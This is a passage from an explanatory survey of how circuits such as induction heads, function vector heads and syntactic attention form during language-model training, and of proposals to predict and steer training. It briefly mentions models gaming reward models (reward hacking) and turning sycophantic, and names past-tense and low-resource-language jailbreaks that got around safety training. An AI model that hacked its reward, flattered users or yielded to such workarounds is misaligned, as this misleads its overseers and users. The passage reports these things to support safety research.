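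That correlation affects ablation results. At first, removing induction heads seemed to harm few-shot learning, though less than removing function vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt then repeated the test on 19 tasks, but when removing one type of head, they kept any that ranked in the top 2 per cent for the other type. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then did about as little damage as removing random heads, while removing function vector heads still did a lot. In the smallest model, the two types mattered about equally. These results show that the larger models can do few-shot tasks without most of their pure induction heads. They can't show how much induction matters in heads with both properties, because the test didn't remove those heads.

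Olsson and colleagues' measure, the improvement in loss between tokens 50 and 500, gave the opposite result. In models with at least 345 million parameters, it depended more on induction heads, although the difference shrank as models got larger. This fits Şahin and colleagues' finding that the measure mostly reflects copying.

Yin and Steinhardt scored the heads of seven Pythia models at eight checkpoints to see how induction heads and function vector heads develop. Induction heads appeared at about step 1,000. Function vector scores began to rise only at about step 16,000 and kept rising until the end of training. Many heads that ended as strong function vector heads earlier had induction scores as high as those of dedicated induction heads, and these scores fell as their function vector scores rose. No head that ended as an induction head had earlier been a function vector head.

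Yin and Steinhardt consider two explanations. The first is that induction may be a stepping stone, which a head stops using once it has learned the more effective mechanism. However, some function vector heads never had high induction scores. The second is that these heads may combine induction with something else, and their induction scores fall because their attention serves several purposes. But removing function vector heads with low induction scores does a lot of damage, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation. Şahin and colleagues found that weakening induction did not delay few-shot learning. This is evidence against a strict stepping-stone account, though their model still had some induction heads.

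The algorithm behind few-shot learning may itself change during training. Accuracy began to improve at about step 1,000, long before function vector scores rose, so the early ability probably relied on another mechanism. This is an inference, because the ablations were run on finished models. The behaviour also kept improving throughout, unlike in the agreement study.

### How common is turnover?

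Induction heads are often replaced during training, but not always. Xu compared the first induction heads to appear in three models with those at the end of training. The overlap was 0.33 in Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B and 0.29 in OLMoE, but the heads changed in different ways. In Pythia and OLMoE, new heads replaced some of the early ones, while OLMo 1B kept all its early heads and added more. Adding heads lowers the overlap even when none leave, so a set that grows from three heads to nine also has an overlap of 0.33.

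*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) describes a history much like that of the agreement circuit. The main contribution to a task moved between heads in layer 7. Two heads had helped earlier in training, but by step 32,000 removing either one improved the result. The number of components needed to recover 80 per cent of the effect fell from 24 at step 1,000 to 13 at step 143,000. *Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction* (2026) found that circuits also keep reorganising for a while after grokking, in all 32 seeds on each of its tasks.

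In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), by contrast, a 124-million-parameter model kept the same five induction heads when its training switched from one collection of web text to another. The circuit had formed before the switch, and the two collections were similar.

A larger change late in training may have more effect. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) followed indirect object identification in a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. The circuit's necessity was between 50 and 70 per cent from 9 billion tokens until the end of the main training stage, at about 4 trillion. After a short final stage with curated data and a falling learning rate, it was 9 to 13 per cent. The model may have moved the computation elsewhere or become better at compensating for damage, and we can't tell which from the drop alone.

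### Which claims hold at another checkpoint?

Biderman and colleagues argue that "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" is the wrong level of description, because training may change which neuron does this. They want theories to describe mechanisms at a level that stays constant, but note that even high-level mechanisms can vary in some settings.

The agreement runs allow a rough check of this advice. The claim that a few late heads carry the subject's number to the last word held in all eleven runs, both at step 2,000 and at the end. The leading head changed between those two points in seven runs. In the other four it stayed the same, but its score changed, in one case from 69 to 51 per cent. Smaller parts are not always less stable, since many of Pythia-1B's neurons outlasted its leading head. In seed 3, however, the entire set of neurons was replaced after a loss spike.

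Claims about the steps of an algorithm are therefore the most likely to carry over between checkpoints, provided the model has already learned the behaviour and the task is simple. The direct evidence for this comes mainly from one task in one family of models, and few-shot learning may be an exception. Claims about which component performs a step, or how much the model depends on it, need a new test at each checkpoint, especially after a loss spike or a change in the data or learning rate. In the agreement study, measuring a component's necessity or sufficiency took one or two seconds on a single graphics processor, so checking all 128 heads of Pythia-1B would take a few minutes.

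## What does training history reveal that the finished model does not?

By the end of Pythia-1B's training, the attention head that had once contributed most to subject-verb agreement contributed almost nothing to it. Someone who studied only the finished model would not learn that it had ever had this role. Naomi Saphra, who researches how language models train, argues that ignoring this history can lead to wrong explanations as well as incomplete ones. Saphra's essay *Interpretability Creationism* (2023), in the online magazine The Gradient, criticises explaining a network's parts as if they had been created in their final form.

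### Why a structure may not be what it seems

Saphra compares interpretability with biology. For centuries, Europeans thought a bird raising a cuckoo's chick was hosting an honoured guest. Once naturalists considered how the cuckoo's habits had evolved, it seemed more likely that the bird had been tricked.

Interpretability researchers may find an orderly pattern in a network and wrongly assume that the network uses it. The pattern may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, having lost a function it had early in training. It may have been a prerequisite for something that developed later. Or it may be a side effect of training that never had a function.

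In simple cases, two experiments would help to tell these apart. One removes the structure from the finished model, and the other stops it from forming during training.

| The structure is | Removing it after training | Stopping it from forming |
|---|---|---|
| in use | hurts performance | hurts performance, unless the network builds a substitute |
| vestigial | has no effect | hurts performance early in training |
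| a prerequisite that is no longer used | has no effect | delays or blocks a later ability |
| a side effect | has no effect | has no effect |

Ablating parts of the finished model gives the same result in the last three rows. It can also make a vestigial part look important, because the rest of the network may have adapted to it, as Saphra explains in a follow-up essay, *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*. Suppose an old head still adds 2 to a word's logit, and a later layer has learned to subtract 2 to cancel it. If we ablate the head, the layer still subtracts 2 and the predictions get worse, even though together they had no net effect on the logit.

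One of Saphra's projects shows how checkpoints can help decide between explanations. Saphra's co-authors had repeatedly trained text classifiers with different seeds, and the finished models fell into clusters. A model's cluster predicted how it would handle unfamiliar examples. The team suspected that runs were getting trapped in different basins, which are regions of low loss separated by higher loss. But one cluster might have been an earlier stage of training that slower runs had not yet left. Checkpoints showed that models near the centre of either cluster became more closely connected to it as training continued, so runs could get trapped, though some other models moved to the cluster that generalised better.

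Saphra accepts that the finished model is enough to show that a neuron responds to a certain property or that a layer contains certain information, and that watching a model train can't establish causes without interventions. The essay recommends that researchers who analyse a finished model repeat the analysis at several earlier checkpoints.

### Selective neurons

Some neurons in image classifiers respond strongly to one class, such as dogs, and weakly to all the others. They look like dog detectors, and many researchers have used such neurons to explain what a network does. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested whether networks need them. They measured a neuron's selectivity as

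selectivity = (m − r) / (m + r)

where m is its average response to its favourite class and r is its average response to the rest. A neuron with m = 0.9 and r = 0.1 scores 0.8, and one that responds equally to everything scores 0.

Because ablation can't show what a network needs in order to learn, Leavitt and Morcos added a penalty on selectivity to the training loss, which pushed training toward less selective solutions. They used convolutional networks, an older design than the transformer. In one network, the penalty raised test accuracy by more than 2 per cent. In another, they cut selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without affecting accuracy, and when they cut it by a factor of about 20, accuracy fell by only 2 per cent. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tried.

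*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) examines why networks develop selective neurons if they do well without them. It follows ResNet-50, an image network, through 90 epochs (passes through the training data). In the early and middle layers, selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch and fell over the next few. Ablating the most selective neurons generally did more damage in those epochs than later.

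They then applied a far stronger penalty than Leavitt and Morcos had found safe. The penalty lowered accuracy for as long as it lasted if it began at the start of training, but hardly changed accuracy if it began after the first epoch.

Ranadive and colleagues conclude that the selective neurons in these layers are vestigial. There is strong evidence that the finished network doesn't need them. It is less clear whether the young network needs selectivity itself, because such a strong penalty could disrupt an untrained network in other ways. Even in the early epochs, ablating random neurons did more damage than ablating selective ones. Networks also recovered if the penalty ended after a few epochs, although recovery took more than 20 further epochs. Ranadive and colleagues don't know how early selectivity helps, and they note that their results may not hold for language models.

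### Features in untrained networks

The simplest historical comparison is between a trained network and one with random weights. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. They scored the features with a common automatic test, in which a language model describes the text that activates a feature, then uses the description to judge whether highlighted words activate it.

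In the largest model, features from the trained and random versions had similar scores. One explanation Heap and colleagues consider is that text already has structure that random weights preserve. If every "cat" enters the network as the same vector, an autoencoder can find a feature for "cat" even though the network has learned nothing. When the researchers replaced each occurrence of a token with a new random vector, the scores fell almost to chance.

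Features in later layers did differ, responding to a wider range of tokens in the trained models but remaining tied to one or a few in the random models. The usual scores also separated trained from random networks better when the models were small. These results show that a good interpretability score is poor evidence that training created a feature, but not that autoencoder features are meaningless. Ge and colleagues' crosscoders could provide better evidence because they separated features present at the start of training from those that formed later.

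However, training history can't reveal every flaw in a method. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used finished language models but kept parts of the autoencoders at or near their random starting values. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on a test of whether features can be used to edit the model's knowledge. The language models were fully trained in both cases, so the problem lay in the autoencoders and the tests, and earlier checkpoints of the language models would not have exposed it.

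### Syntactic attention

The most thorough test of Saphra's argument comes from masked language models, such as BERT, which use the text on both sides of a gap to fill in the missing word. Some of their attention heads link grammatically related words. In "The bird builds nests", one head might link "builds" to its subject and another to its object. Clark and colleagues described such heads in finished models in 2019. That year, Voita and colleagues found that removing them did more damage than removing other heads. But neither finding showed that a model needs these heads to learn grammar.

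In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT with three random seeds. They measured syntactic attention by how often the best head for each relation picked out the correct word. They tested grammar with BLiMP, a set of 67,000 sentence pairs such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The model has to score the correct sentence higher, so guessing would be right half the time.

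Syntactic attention jumped about 20,000 steps into training, just as the loss began to fall steeply. It then levelled off while the loss kept falling, and grammar scores rose sharply soon afterwards. Chen and colleagues call these two points the structure onset and the capabilities onset. To test whether the second depends on the first, they changed the training loss:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × attention between grammatically related words

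A positive λ suppresses syntactic attention and a negative λ promotes it. The table shows the results after 100,000 steps. Each model was fine-tuned on GLUE, a set of language tasks.

| Syntactic attention | Prediction loss | Grammar (BLiMP) | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

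Promoting syntactic attention brought both onsets forward, and constantly suppressing it prevented both. This is good evidence that syntactic attention, or something closely tied to it, helps the model learn grammar. Chen and colleagues call syntactic attention necessary, but the suppressed models still got 67 per cent of the pairs right, so they must have handled some of the grammar in another way. The penalty probably also discouraged attention to nearby words in general, because grammatically related words are often close together. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a related factor could be responsible, but note that when they shifted the structure onset, the capabilities onset still followed it.

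Studying only the finished models would have been misleading. Across 25 BERT models with different seeds, syntactic attention did not correlate with either the loss or the grammar score. *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg* suggests that the models may have differed too little for an effect to show. Another possible explanation is that a model needs only a certain amount of syntactic attention, because in the runs with promotion, grammar began to improve before syntactic attention levelled off. If all 25 models had passed that threshold, the remaining differences would not matter.

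The experiments also suggest that syntactic attention competes with another strategy. When Chen and colleagues suppressed syntactic attention, the loss dropped at about step 6,000, well before the usual drop. They infer that the model had found an alternative, perhaps one that uses words from anywhere in the passage.

Researchers tried to get the benefits of both strategies by suppressing syntactic attention only briefly. After 3,000 steps of suppression, syntactic attention emerged sooner and more strongly than usual, and the final loss was 1.75 rather than 1.77. That difference means the model gives the correct word only about 2 per cent more probability on average, and the advantage was no longer significant in longer runs. When suppression continued well past the drop in loss at step 6,000, the usual jump in syntactic attention never came. Models performed worst when suppression ended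 during that drop. Learning one strategy first can therefore block another, although the experiments don't show exactly what the alternative strategy was.

### Predicting, intervening and designing

Biderman and colleagues, again including Saphra, turn the argument for studying training into a research programme with three goals, each harder than the one before. The goals are to predict a model's properties before training finishes, to intervene when a run is developing undesirable ones, and eventually to design training that produces the properties researchers want. Reaching these goals would suggest that researchers understand training but wouldn't prove it, because they could predict results by fitting a curve to past runs, or find a good training setup by trying many, without knowing why it works.

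Developers can already forecast a model's loss well from its size and training compute. Particular behaviours are harder to predict. For example, nobody can yet reliably predict which passages a large model will memorise word for word. Partly trained checkpoints of the same model give better forecasts than smaller, fully trained models, which is some evidence that a run's history contains useful information.

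Designing a model's behavior through training is further away. Suppose a developer wants an image generator to show women in each profession in the same proportion as in real life. Matching that proportion in the training data doesn't achieve this, and according to Biderman and colleagues, no current training method does.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that the mathematics for such a programme is beginning to appear, and calls it learning mechanics. The evidence includes networks simple enough to solve exactly, results for networks of infinite width, laws that relate loss to scale, and patterns that recur across architectures. The paper compares learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology.

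Simon and colleagues see two main ways the theory could help interpretability. Researchers could use it to test the field's assumptions, such as the idea that features are directions in activation space, by working out when training would make them true. They could also use it to explain how mechanisms form. Simon and colleagues cite studies of induction heads by Bietti and colleagues and by Reddy as early examples of theory prompted by interpretability findings. These examples support the claim that such a theory is possible, but they cover only one small circuit in simplified networks.

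### The case for studying finished models

A developer can test whether switching off a head will stop a behaviour in a deployed model by ablating that head, without knowing the training history. The history could even lead the developer to the wrong head, as it would for agreement in Pythia-1B. Saphra's argument applies to broader claims about how an ability arose.

The developers of leading commercial models don't publish their checkpoints, so only they can apply Saphra's proposal to the models people use most. Biderman and colleagues argue that an explanation of a training process would apply to every model the process produces, which would reduce the need to study each one. But outside researchers would still need to know how a commercial model was trained, and developers keep many of those details secret.

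Interventions such as those of Chen and colleagues, or Olsson and colleagues' smeared keys, provide causal evidence, which addresses the objection that checkpoints show only correlations. But these interventions require retraining, which is expensive, so the best causal evidence comes from models much smaller than the leading ones.

Theories of small models may not carry over to large ones either. Simon and colleagues concede that the networks they can explain are primitive compared with large language models, but argue that partial theories can still be useful. One theory of very wide networks shows how to adjust the learning rate as a model gets wider, so engineers can tune the rate on a small transformer and use the result in a much larger one. This success concerns a training setting, however, and the theories of circuit formation have not yet passed a comparable test.

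Simon and colleagues argue that people who oversee AI will need a theory of how neural networks learn that they can understand themselves. They are replying to researchers who expect AI systems to work out the theory, making human effort on it unnecessary. Biderman and colleagues add that automated research could produce better models without explaining why those models fail. Both arguments are compatible with using AI in the research, provided that people can check its explanations.

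Finally, developers need ways to fix a model after training, even if they know its history. Biderman and colleagues accept this but argue that the field relies too heavily on such fixes. Users have got around safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense or translating it into a language with little training data. Even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards. Biderman and colleagues therefore want changes to training to supplement these fixes. Keeping the fixes is reasonable, since a developer who finds a fault just before release can't wait for a better theory of training.

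### Early warning

Safety researchers would like to detect a dangerous ability or tendency while it is still forming. Researchers have found most internal precursors, including syntactic attention, only in hindsight. Howe forecast copying, and Snell and colleagues forecast test performance. These forecasts came closer to a warning system, but neither concerned a dangerous behaviour.

During reinforcement learning from human feedback, a later stage of training, a reward model that imitates human judgements scores the language model's answers. Reward hacking occurs when these scores rise while the quality that people see falls. Abahana and colleagues (2026) predicted reward hacking from signals such as the reward model's uncertainty and the variety of the answers. Given one case that led to reward hacking and one that did not, their method would rate the first as riskier 82 per cent of the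 time.

That accuracy is well above chance but could still produce many false alarms. If 5 per cent of checkpoints lead to reward hacking, a method of roughly this accuracy might catch three quarters of them and wrongly flag a quarter of the others, so only about one warning in seven would be correct. Using the signals also doesn't require understanding a circuit.

Some useful forecasts don't need training history. Jones and colleagues (2025) tested a finished model on a small sample of requests to estimate how often rare harmful behaviours would occur in use. Their method could extrapolate to up to a thousand times as many requests.

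### Intervention during training

The strongest evidence that a dangerous ability can be prevented comes from changing the training data. O'Brien and colleagues (2026) trained three 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, filtered in different ways to remove text related to biological weapons. The filtered models did not acquire the targeted knowledge, and it was difficult to teach it to them through further training. Attempts to make a finished model forget something, by contrast, may only hide it. The result supports acting before training ends, but the filtering did not require knowing how any circuit forms.

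Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, makes more direct use of how gradient descent builds a network by letting the developer choose which weights can learn from certain data. This concentrates the resulting ability in one part of the network, and switching off that part can then remove the ability with less damage to other abilities. Biderman and colleagues cite both this method and the filtering experiment as examples of more robust safeguards.

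Other interventions combine measurements inside the model with changes to its training. Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) found directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Movement along one of these directions during fine-tuning correlated strongly with changes in the trait. Steering the activations along the direction during fine-tuning limited how much of the trait the model acquired. Chen and colleagues also used the directions to identify training examples likely to produce the trait.

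Borkar and colleagues (2025) found that removing some people's personal information from the training data can make a model memorise more of the personal information that remains. Developers who change training data therefore need to test for side effects as well as whether the change worked.

A complete system would measure the model at successive checkpoints and compare the results with limits set in advance. If a result crossed a limit, developers would change the data or return to an earlier checkpoint, then check that the problem did not come back. Researchers have demonstrated some of these steps separately, but nobody has published a test of the whole process on a large model.
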